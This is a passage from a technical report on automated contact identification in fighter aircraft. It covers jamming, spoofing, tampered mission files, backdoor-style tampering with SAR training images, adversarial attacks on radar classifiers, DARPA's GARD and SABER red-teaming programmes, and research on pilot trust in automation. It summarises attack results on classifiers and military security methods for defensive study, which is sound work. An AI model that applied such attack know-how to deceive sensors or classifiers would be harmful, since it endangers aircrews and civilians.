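An enemy who knows how an aircraft identifies contacts can try to jam the signals it relies on or mislead it with false signals and decoys. Someone with access to the ground systems could alter the mission data before takeoff or the examples used to train a classifier. Even without enemy interference, an aircraft can meet conditions that nobody prepared it for. A defence against one of these problems often does nothing about the others; encryption, for example, cannot restore a jammed signal.

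### Jamming

Jamming hides a signal in noise, which reduces availability and continuity. It is usually the easiest of these problems to notice, because the receiver loses the signal. The aircraft can then switch to a source the jammer cannot affect, such as inertial navigation. If that drifts by one nautical mile (1,852 metres) an hour, the position is wrong by about 185 metres after six minutes. The software has to increase the stated uncertainty at the same rate. If it keeps reporting the satellite receiver's uncertainty of 10 metres, other aircraft will fail to match the aircraft's reports to their own tracks.

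Jamming also makes a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that a contact is an enemy, much as expired codes do. In the earlier two-sided example, if jamming blocks 60 per cent of all replies, the chance that a non-replying contact is an enemy drops from 51 to about 8 per cent.

### False signals and decoys

A receiver can reject many false signals if the genuine ones carry a code that only the holder of a current secret key can produce. Mode 5 IFF and the military signals of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, use encryption for this. A valid code shows that the sender had the key, but the contents may still be wrong, as when a friendly aircraft with a navigation fault reports the wrong position. A delayed copy of a genuine signal may also pass the check unless the receiver tests its age, and captured equipment may hold a working key until someone cancels it.

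Comparing sensors that rely on different physics helps when authentication is missing or has failed. Satellite and inertial positions should agree to within the inertial drift, about half a metre per second in the example above. If they differ by 300 metres one minute after they last matched, drift cannot be the explanation. After ten minutes, drift could explain the same difference, so the comparison becomes weaker with time. A third source, such as a radar that matches the ground below to a stored map, may then be needed to determine the cause.

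No code can authenticate a radar echo or a patch of heat, so detecting decoys also requires cross-checks between different types of sensor. If a decoy fooled a radar 90 per cent of the time and an infrared sensor 20 per cent of the time, and the two sensors erred independently, it would fool both 18 per cent of the time. A second radar of the same type would add almost no protection, because it would tend to make the same errors as the first.

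Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing some real targets. Suppose the radar accepts every real target, cloud hides 30 per cent of them from the infrared sensor, and the enemy puts out ten decoys for each real target. With radar alone, one accepted contact in ten is real. When both sensors must agree, 28 per cent are real, which is much better but still a poor basis for firing. The aircraft also misses three real targets in ten.

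### Altered files and training data

A mission data file can carry a digital signature, which software calculates from the file's contents and a secret key. If anyone changes even one character afterwards, the signature check fails and the aircraft can reject the file. Version control records who changed which entry, when and why, so engineers can trace a bad entry and restore the last good version.

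A file with a valid signature can still contain mistakes. The incomplete file in the earlier example, which lacked a missile radar's new mode, would pass every check. Last year's file would also pass because its signature is still valid, so the aircraft also has to check that the version is current and suits the region. Someone authorised to sign can still sign a harmful change. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes that harder but slows down urgent updates.

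Training data are harder to protect because developers cannot inspect a trained classifier entry by entry. They can record where each image came from, which sensor took it, who labelled it and how it has been processed since. If they later distrust a source, they can retrain the classifier without its images.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) examines tampering that changes the background of each training image according to the type of vehicle shown, but leaves the vehicle unchanged. A classifier could then learn the background instead of the vehicle. The images came from MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images that the US military released in the 1990s. This type of radar builds detailed pictures of the ground from echoes collected as it moves.

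MSTAR has a similar weakness without any tampering. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on images with the middle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten types and 99.1 per cent for a network given the whole image. Records of origin would not reveal this problem, because the images are genuine and the labels are correct.

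The experiment shows only that the second network could have relied on the background, not that it did. A network that saw just the vehicle and its immediate surroundings also did well, at 98.5 per cent. Tests in new places provide evidence that networks do rely on the background.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A recognition system should cope with new types of target and unseen imaging conditions, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field. Shaya tested the effect of a change of scene using ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and scored 96.8 per cent on other images from the same places. It scored 22.8 per cent on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Hiding the background raised that to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some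 of the errors, but most of the loss remained and must have other causes.

A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 per cent. In the collection's own published results, the two kinds of network rank in the opposite order, both below 20 per cent, so their ranking probably depends on how researchers train them.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. It averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training images differed by 15 degrees in how steeply the radar looked down, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. These networks had only 230 training images per type, and more data might reduce the drop.

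The most worrying result came when only some vehicle types were missing from the library. Shaya gave the network images of 30 types at the test angle, but it had seen the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30 types in the library. If all 40 types were equally common, overall accuracy would be about 54 per cent, which would not show that the network rarely recognised a quarter of the types.

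Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. Because the aircraft's viewing angle is known, software can find the library image of each candidate type with the nearest angle and pass the decision to an analyst if the two angles differ too much. This should work for gaps in the library that somebody can list in advance, but it won't catch a damaged vehicle or an unusual background.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores how far each input departs from the training data, and the software reports "unknown" when the score exceeds a set limit. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on machine uncertainty, evaluates these detectors with a common measure, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It also points out that researchers disagree about what "unfamiliar" means. Some count only new types of object, while others include known objects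 in a new setting.

A good test score for a detector of unfamiliar inputs may be weak evidence of how well it handles the case that matters to a crew. *GEPC* (2026) tests its detector on radar images of the sea, treating open water as familiar and any image containing a ship as unfamiliar. Success would show that the detector notices a ship on an empty sea, but noticing a new class of warship among known ones is harder. The limit for rejecting unfamiliar inputs is also a compromise, since a detector with a strict limit would reject nearly everything after a move to a new region and leave the crew with no classifier.

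### When 90 per cent means 72

A low confidence score might seem to do the same job as a detector, but a classifier's score is not automatically a probability. A typical network gives each class *i* a raw score *s*ᵢ and converts it into a percentage with the formula

confidence in class *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all classes *j*.

The network's percentages for the known classes add up to 100 for any image, even if the vehicle belongs to none of those classes. The formula that produces them does not account for how often the network is right. Training can also inflate the highest percentage by continuing to push the raw scores apart long after the network classifies its training images correctly.

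Engineers check the scores by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many in each group were correct. In this invented example, the classifier only decides whether an object is a missile launcher, and each row covers 100 detections at the familiar location and 100 at a new one.

| Original score | Correct, familiar location | Gap | Recalibrated score | Correct, new location | Gap after recalibration |
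|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 6 points | 54% | 38 | 16 points |
| 70% | 59 | 11 points | 59% | 41 | 18 points |
| 90% | 72 | 18 points | 72% | 47 | 25 points |
| 99% | 88 | 11 points | 88% | 58 | 30 points |

Of the 100 detections scored at 90 per cent, 72 prove correct, a gap of 18 points. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the raw scores by the same number before they are converted to confidences. The natural logarithm of the odds is 2.20 at 90 per cent confidence (odds of 9 to 1) and 0.94 at 72 per cent. Dividing 2.20 by 2.33 gives 0.94, and the same divisor corrects the other rows here, though a single correction rarely fits real results this well.

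Recalibration can change a decision. Under the 95 per cent standard for firing in the earlier example, a detection scored at 99 per cent would pass before recalibration but fail afterwards, at 88 per cent. Recalibration does not make the classifier better at distinguishing launchers from other objects, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

At the new location, detections with a recalibrated score of 72 per cent are correct only 47 times in 100. The recalibration relied on a relationship between scores and accuracy that no longer holds in the new conditions. Recalibrating again requires labelled examples from the new location, which a newly arrived squadron may not have. Even if the squadron checks 100 detections and finds 72 correct, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 63 to 81 per cent.

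Shaya describes the wrong names given to missing vehicles as confident misidentifications, but the study reports only which names the network chose, not their scores. Low scores might have warned a user in some of those cases.

### Deliberate attacks on classifiers

An enemy can also look for small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. The usual defence is to create such altered images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three radar image classifiers this way and tested them against an attacker who knows each network's inner workings and may change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

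| Network | Images | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | MSTAR, 10 vehicle types | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| AlexNet | MSTAR, 10 vehicle types | 92.3% | 75.4% |
| Two-Stream | MSTAR, 10 vehicle types | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| Attn-CNN | FUSAR-Ship, 5 ship types | 54.5% | 42.4% |

Of the three networks, the one that did best on unaltered vehicle images lost the most accuracy under attack, so ordinary accuracy would have been a bad guide for choosing among them. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also shrank the networks to fit small onboard processors. AlexNet became 18 times smaller and lost only about two points of accuracy under attack, but a version of Attn-CNN tuned for speed on limited hardware lost five.

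In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), standard attacks succeeded about 70 to 73 per cent of the time on average against eight MSTAR classifiers. That paper used different networks and divided the images differently, so comparing its results with those in the table doesn't show how much the special training helps.

These tests probably overstate some dangers and miss others. An enemy can rarely edit the digital image inside an aircraft, but can change what the sensor detects. *APRICOT* (2019) presents more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to make software detect objects that are not there. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tests a defence on 500 MSTAR images and includes changes that could physically occur in a vehicle's radar reflection. The defence can be adjusted, but strengthening it reduces accuracy.

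### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on such attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, so the programme aimed to develop defences that would work against broad categories of attack, along with a theory of why classifiers are vulnerable.

Its best-documented products are tools for testing. Armory is a virtual testbed that lets researchers try a defence against known attacks and repeat the test under altered scenarios (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gives developers attacks and defences to use, and the APRICOT photographs let different teams test against the same patches. IBM later adapted the toolbox to military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*.

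DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, called the resulting defences state of the art, but DARPA's summary of the programme includes no error rates to support that.

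A year later, DARPA's *SABER*, the page for the second programme, still stated that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers usually control the data and can see inside the model, so their attack success rates may not carry over to combat. However, an enemy can combine methods. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that past work had focused too much on the model. The surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and data links are also open to attack.

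SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems under realistic conditions. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a rotary-wing drone fail its mission. The programme scores the red team with

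*R* = 1 / (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the θ weights add up to 1. By the third experiment of each exercise, *R* should be 20 per cent above its starting value.

*R* can rise without the attacks doing more damage. With equal weights and all three quantities at 0.5, *R* is 2. If the team works faster and *T* falls to 0.2, *R* rises to 2.5, which exceeds the target even though the vehicle loses no more speed than before. Commanders would need to see *P* by itself to judge the risk to a system.

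The work is still at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its part could run until 2028. The plans for the drone exercise include ordinary cameras and optional thermal cameras, but no radar. Even good results would therefore be of little help in judging how easily an enemy could deceive a fighter's radar identification.

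## Helping pilots judge when to rely on an automated assessment

Some of a system's assessments will be wrong, however carefully engineers build and protect it. The pilot can follow an assessment, reject it or take time to check it, but people often skip the check even when it would be easy. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which a computer deliberately gave student volunteers wrong prompts. They made errors about 65 per cent of the time, although their flight instruments contradicted the prompts. Trained pilots might do better, but showing them a correct reading does not guarantee that they will use it.

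### False missile warnings

Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, had US Air Force F-16 pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor. The sensor had two levels of automation and three false-alarm rates. Cafarelli had already described the experiment in her 1998 MIT thesis of the same title. The Air Force office responsible for missile warning systems paid for the experiment.

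As false alarms became more frequent, the pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation and reacted more slowly to warnings, and more missiles hit their aircraft. The slowing seemed to level off at high false-alarm rates. A missile that flies 5 kilometres at an average of 600 metres per second arrives in about eight seconds, so a pilot who spends two seconds wondering whether a warning is real has used about a quarter of that time.

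Even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of drawbacks and benefits in a difficult and dangerous task. The earlier flare example supports the pilots' choice, because releasing flares was worthwhile there even when only 1 per cent of warnings were real.

Pilots' choice between the two levels was less sound. False alarms led them to favour the lower level, although the higher one improved their survival in the scenarios tested. An air force that chose its settings based on pilots' preferences could therefore lose more aircraft.

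Ignoring alerts can also have a benefit. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes student pilots who did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for conflicting traffic. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students obeyed fewer of them, and their tracking improved. Requiring pilots to respond to every warning would take attention away from flying.

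Missed threats should affect pilots differently from false alarms. If a sensor sometimes misses a real launch, the pilot has to keep searching for missiles even when there is no warning. Raising the threshold to remove false alarms therefore spares the pilot from responding to them but adds to the work of searching.

### Do first impressions last?

Pilots seldom know a system's error rate, so they judge it by what they see it do. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied this with 28 participants in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each participant used a tablet to direct four collaborative combat aircraft against enemy air defences, and some of the contacts were decoys.

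The tablet combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact. Under the rules of the exercise, a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open each aircraft's data to check the score. Each mission had five contacts, and after each decision a message showed whether it was right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

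Mean trust was 3.82 in missions where the advice was good at the start, whether or not it stayed good, and 2.37 in the others. Participants also followed more of the advice and identified more contacts correctly when the advice started well. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the beginning of a mission anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed later. Trust seemed to reset when a new mission began.

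The two averages don't prove this by themselves. The last column of the table shows what would happen if participants had no anchoring and gave a 4 during good advice and a 2 during bad advice, with equal time on each contact.

| Advice on the five contacts | Average trust without anchoring (invented ratings) |
|---|---|
| All good | 4.0 |
| Three good, then two bad | 3.2 |
| Three bad, then two good | 2.8 |
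| All bad | 2.0 |

The two missions that start well would average 3.6 and the other two 2.4, close to the real results. Anchoring is better supported by the lack of a significant difference in trust between the mission that went bad and the one that stayed good, or between the two that began badly. But with 28 people the test could easily miss a moderate difference, so anchoring is plausible but not established.

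CAE, a flight simulator maker, ran and funded the study, partly to validate a trust scale from its own earlier research. Participants' ratings on that scale did not significantly predict how well they identified contacts or how often they followed advice. Ratings on a separate questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both, at 0.41 and 0.48 respectively. By then participants had seen their results, so success may have raised their trust rather than the other way round.

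Pilots also get much less feedback on real missions. A pilot who fires at a distant contact may not learn for hours whether the identification was right, and so can hardly adjust their trust to match the system's accuracy.

### Stated trust and actual use

Commanders may not be able to tell from a questionnaire how much pilots will rely on automation. In a US Army experiment by Ranes and colleagues, 17 aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, each did four trials of about five minutes with four tasks running at once. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in half of the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other half. They used it about equally at both levels, and neither their general attitude to automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it.

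The task itself mattered more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management to automation in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 per cent of the time that automation was on, but aviators did not find the work any easier. They were more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to use automation when they rated their workload higher. If the same happens in combat, pilots will accept advice more readily when they have less time to check it.

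Five minutes may have been too short for pilots to notice the difference in reliability. Seeing two wrong results out of ten hardly helps a pilot tell the systems apart, because that outcome has a 23 per cent chance with the less reliable system and a 19 per cent chance with the better one. A pilot would need to see about 40 results to identify the system and be wrong only one time in 20.

In another Army experiment, an hour was not enough for a system's accuracy to have much effect on operators' trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators a simulated search mission and a system that flagged enemy armoured vehicles. The system was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the others, and all of them had to confirm each vehicle themselves. The researchers wanted a clear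 difference in trust to use in later studies. They expected the groups to differ by about one standard deviation, but the difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations, and neither of two established trust questionnaires detected it.

That result does not show that operators ignore accuracy. The pandemic kept the study from reaching its planned 34 participants, and with only 11 people in each group, the estimate is so uncertain that the expected effect is still barely possible. Operators with the more accurate system did rate it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over their own judgment when in doubt. But these were two of many questions, so the differences could be due to chance.

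Wilson and colleagues also found that the most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good system and the poor one. If this holds up, it suggests that tired crews do not simply follow the machine's recommendations. However, dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. Every session also took place in the evening, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours, so the study had few rested people for comparison.

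Trainers need to count separately how often a pilot accepts correct advice and how often the pilot rejects wrong advice, because the overall rate at which a pilot follows a system doesn't show whether the pilot can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two pilots each follow it 80 times. The first follows all the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones, so this pilot can tell when the system is wrong. The second follows 64 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones, which is what choosing 80 cases at random would produce on average.

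The pilot's own ability matters as well. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a definition by Okamura and Yamada that takes it into account. Let P_auto be the chance that the automation succeeds at a task, P_man the chance that the pilot succeeds without it, and P_trust the pilot's estimate of P_auto. Trust is too high when

P_trust > P_man > P_auto,

and too low when

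P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

Misjudging a system's accuracy changes the outcome only when it leads the pilot to rely on the less accurate assessment, whether their own or the system's. A pilot who identifies 80 per cent of contacts correctly will follow a system they believe is right 90 per cent of the time. If the system's actual accuracy is 70 per cent, this is overtrust. If it is 85 per cent, the pilot still overestimates the system but is right to follow it.

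### One unreliable drone among several

A pilot with several uncrewed aircraft has to judge each one. Earlier laboratory studies found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable component could reduce people's trust in the others. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this on 13 experienced fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*.

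Each pilot flew six simulated scenarios with four drones, and in four of the scenarios one drone made errors. The pilots had to report odd behaviour and choose a drone to strike a ground target. The faulty drone did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones, but it increased their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

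It makes sense for a pilot to judge each drone's reliability separately only if the drones' errors are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all four drones carry the same faulty mission data file. A drone with the faulty file misidentifies half of its contacts, and one with a good file misidentifies 5 per cent. After one drone makes a mistake, the chance that the file is faulty rises to about 53 per cent, and the chance that another drone will misidentify its next contact rises from about 10 to 29 per cent. A pilot who blamed only the first drone would then trust the others too much. To prevent this, the display would have to show which software and data the drones share, which would give the pilot more to read.

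### Current confidence or an average

A pilot who knows only a classifier's average accuracy cannot tell when to rely on it. Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but 92 per cent of the time for the four contacts in five that are clear and 32 per cent for the rest. A pilot who is right 70 per cent of the time in both conditions should follow the classifier on the clear contacts and decide alone on the others. That gives about 88 correct identifications in 100, compared with 80 for always following the classifier.

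In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared two kinds of information about a decision aid's reliability. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others had a continuously updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the system's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work.

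A wrong response to icing soon affects how the aircraft flies, so the pilot has a chance to correct it, but a wrong identification may not become apparent until after the shot. The benefit of confidence scores also depends on their matching real accuracy. In the CAE missions with bad advice, the confidence score was misleading, so watching it more closely would not have helped unless the participant also checked the underlying data.

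The main constraints on displaying automated assessments in a fighter are space and the pilot's attention. Taylor describes a prototype helmet display for a pilot whose aircraft is dogfighting under automatic control. It showed whether the automation classed the aircraft as on the offensive or the defensive, and the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots liked the offensive or defensive indicator, but the chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The helmet had little room for extra symbols. The automation also updated its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed that people could follow.

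Smoothing the displayed confidence also makes pilots see a sudden drop later. If confidence drops suddenly from 95 to 40 per cent and the display shows a three-second average, the displayed figure takes about 0.8 seconds to fall below 80 and three seconds to reach 40. One compromise is to smooth small changes but show large drops at once.

Some of the pilots who tried Taylor's display wanted to see the indicator only when they were on the defensive. Hiding it at other times would reduce clutter, but a failed indicator would then look the same as one hidden because the pilot was not on the defensive.

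Designers also have to decide whether an aid should describe the situation or tell the pilot what to do. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* compared the two options with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that recommended an action. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and command displays did the most harm. The paper therefore favours status displays in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

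The requirement for perfect reliability may be too strict. Suppose pilots succeed 85 per cent of the time with a status display and 90 per cent with a command display when the information is correct, but 30 and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The command display then gives better results overall if the aid is right more than 80 per cent of the time. It is also faster to follow. A command to release flares makes sense because a mistake does little harm and the pilot may have only seconds to act. A command to fire at an aircraft is much riskier, and a status display gives the pilot more reason to look at the evidence.

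### Access to each sensor's data

A fused score of 85 per cent could come from several sensor readings that moderately agree, or from one nearly certain reading and another that conflicts with it. The pilot can tell these cases apart only by seeing what each source contributed, as participants in the CAE study could on their tablets.

Opening the sensor data takes time and makes the pilot look down at a screen. If each of three sensor pages takes four seconds, a contact closing at 600 metres per second gets 7.2 kilometres nearer in the meantime. If the findings of Ranes and colleagues carry over to combat, busy pilots will often skip the pages and accept the recommendation.

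A short summary beside the contact would take less time to read, perhaps two seconds. It could list each source with the identity it supports and the age of its last measurement. Sources that depend on the same measurement should share a line, or the pilot may count one radar report three times. However, the software has to track where the data came from, and the pilot loses details such as the shape of a radar signal. An operator on the ground or in a radar aircraft may have more time to study those details, if the data link is working.

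### Degraded equipment

The absence of a warning can encourage reliance. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 non-pilots search for enemy ships in a simulated surveillance aircraft. An automated pilot either followed set waypoints, leaving the participant to steer around dangerous ships, or avoided the ships by itself. Automatic avoidance reduced damage, especially when there were many fast ships.

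In a few of the busiest runs, however, the software could not find a safe path. It continued towards the enemy without giving a warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant intervened. Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this as an example of over-reliance. In the busy runs, 70.3 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after steering around the ships themselves, compared with 44.4 per cent after automatic avoidance. Some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two questions, since one was about how many ships of a certain type had appeared and the other was about which part of the search area had been emptiest.

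A warning also has to be noticeable. Wickens, Gore and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 realistic cockpit simulator studies of unexpected events to test a model of what pilots fail to notice. They point out that inconspicuous changes outside the centre of vision have contributed to many accidents. A small grey code at the edge of a display is therefore a poor way to tell pilots that a sensor has failed.

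Flashing a message for every fault would create another alarm problem. If 20 components each drop out briefly once every two hours, the pilot gets ten messages an hour, most of which will not affect the decision at hand. Marking the assessments that rely on the failed equipment would be better. For instance, if the aircraft's IFF interrogator stops working, the display should replace "no reply" with "IFF unavailable" on every contact and lower its confidence in any assessment that depended on the missing replies. This adds almost nothing for the pilot to read, but developers must work out in advance which assessments each fault affects, and test them all.

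Equipment can also help pilots divide their attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an attention calibration system in live air combat manoeuvres with simulated automation in control. The pilots did other combat tasks while monitoring the automation, and the researchers recorded their gaze and head position. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported less workload and trusted the automation more. DARPA partly funded the work.

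More trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable. A stronger test would have the automation start to fail and measure how quickly pilots notice. Such a system also needs to track the pilot's eyes reliably and have a rule for where the pilot should look. If that rule doesn't account for an unexpected threat, the system could direct the pilot's attention away from it.

### Reasons for a classification

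A confidence score doesn't show what could change it. For the silent contact described earlier, the crew also needed to know that the score depended on a single missing IFF reply.

An explanation shown in the cockpit could state the strongest evidence for the label, the strongest evidence against it and the missing evidence that would be most useful. For a contact labelled hostile, it might read "Flying fast, no IFF reply; on air route; no visual check". These 11 words take about three seconds to read, during which a contact closing at 600 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres. Pilots could read longer explanations before the contact becomes urgent or after the flight.

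When an automated system doesn't explain its actions, people may invent explanations. Participants in the study by Agbeyibor and colleagues disliked how little they could see of how the automated pilot worked. Two thought its movements were deliberate suggestions, although it was not able to make suggestions.

The evidence for explanations is weaker than the evidence for confidence displays, because McGuirl and Sarter tested confidence displays, not explanations. A fluent explanation could make a wrong label more convincing. If the software has learned to recognise backgrounds instead of vehicles, "matches a missile launcher" does not explain how it chose the label. Giving pilots the evidence against a label should make them less likely to believe a wrong one, but only when the software has detected that evidence.

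### Training on failures

Pilots also need to learn how the system behaves when it fails. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people must keep adjusting how much they rely on a system when its performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. A demonstration in which everything works gives pilots no practice at this. If early accuracy does anchor trust, such a demonstration could even make them slower to notice a later failure.

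Some participants in the automated-pilot study said that, having seen it fail, they would trust it with general navigation in open areas but not close to enemy ships. Trainers could teach this kind of specific knowledge by varying the conditions that weaken a system, such as cloud, jamming, old mission data or a radar missing from the files. Some failures should come late in a session after a long run of good advice, and some should affect several sources at once. Experienced pilots can also help designers find out which qualities of a system lead people to trust it, as test pilots did in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016).

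A one-hour session could hold twelve five-minute runs, four of them with a failure. For a squadron of 30 pilots, two sessions each a year would take 60 simulator hours that could otherwise go to tactics practice. Pilots could also come to trust the system too little if it is wrong in a third of training runs but in only 2 per cent of flights. Instructors should tell them the real failure rate and include runs in which the correct decision is to accept a surprising assessment at once.

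### A ten-second cross-check

These findings suggest a five-step routine that pilots could practise until it becomes automatic. At about two seconds a step, it takes about ten seconds. The routine is only a proposal, and a squadron would have to test it in a simulator before using it.

1. **Age.** Check how long ago a sensor last measured the contact.
2. **Sources.** Count the independent kinds of evidence for the label, not the number of reports.
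3. **Equipment.** Look for a fault or jamming that could have produced that evidence.
4. **Contradictions.** Look for one fact that does not fit, such as an air route or a friendly aircraft expected nearby.
5. **Action.** Decide whether the remaining evidence is enough for the intended action, or only for a less drastic one.

Suppose the display labels a contact hostile with 90 per cent confidence, and the last measurement is one second old. The evidence is a missing IFF reply and a "hostile" label from a ship, but the summary shows that the ship relied on a missing reply too. The display also reports jamming, which could explain both missing replies. The pilot therefore has little reason to believe the label. The label might still justify turning away, asking a controller or pointing a camera at the contact, but not firing.

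How much the routine helps depends on how many errors it catches. If 90 of 100 contacts labelled "hostile" really are enemies, and the check stops half of the ten mistaken shots but also 5 per cent of the correct ones, about 90 contacts pass and 94.5 per cent of them are enemies. That is a large improvement, but still just short of the 95 per cent standard for firing in the earlier example. The pilot would need new evidence, such as a visual identification, to exceed it comfortably.

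The check will miss a common-cause failure that leaves no trace in the cockpit. If every aircraft carries the same incomplete mission data, the track will be fresh, the equipment will report no faults and several aircraft may produce the same wrong assessment. Pilots can also start completing the steps without thinking, especially if the answer is nearly always "carry on". Trainers can watch for this by counting how many planted errors each pilot catches.

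Pilots don't always have time to check an assessment. The approaching contact described earlier could fire after 33 seconds or after eight, depending on the range of its missiles. With 33 seconds, a ten-second check would leave 23 to act, but with eight, the contact could fire before the pilot had finished checking. A missile warning may leave even less time, so the pilot should release flares first and check afterwards. Commanders need to decide before the flight which actions a pilot may take on an unchecked assessment, and pilots need to practise those actions too.

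## Deciding what the aircraft may do without asking

Commanders and designers can give software four levels of authority. They can set the level separately for each action, so one aircraft may use all four.

| Level | What the software does | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the facts, such as a missile's direction | No action follows |
| Recommend | Proposes an action and waits for consent | No action follows |
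| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a short delay | The action goes ahead |
| Act alone | Acts at once and tells the pilot | The action has already happened |

Hobbs and Li describe humans as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop approves every action, which suits decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a route. When people cannot decide fast enough, a human on the loop can supervise while the software acts. Where regular communication is impossible, the software may have to act unsupervised, with humans out of the loop.

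The operator of an uncrewed aircraft might be silent because they consent, because they are distracted or because the link is jammed. If the aircraft may act unless the operator vetoes it, jamming leaves it to act without human control, whereas an aircraft that needs consent can't act at all while the link is jammed.

### Matching the level to the action

The right level depends on the time available, whether anyone can undo a mistake, the harm from a wrong action and the quality of the data. The levels in this table are suggestions.

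| Action | Time available | Can a mistake be undone? | Harm if wrong | Data needed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point a sensor at a contact | Seconds or minutes | Yes | Slight | Rough direction | Act alone |
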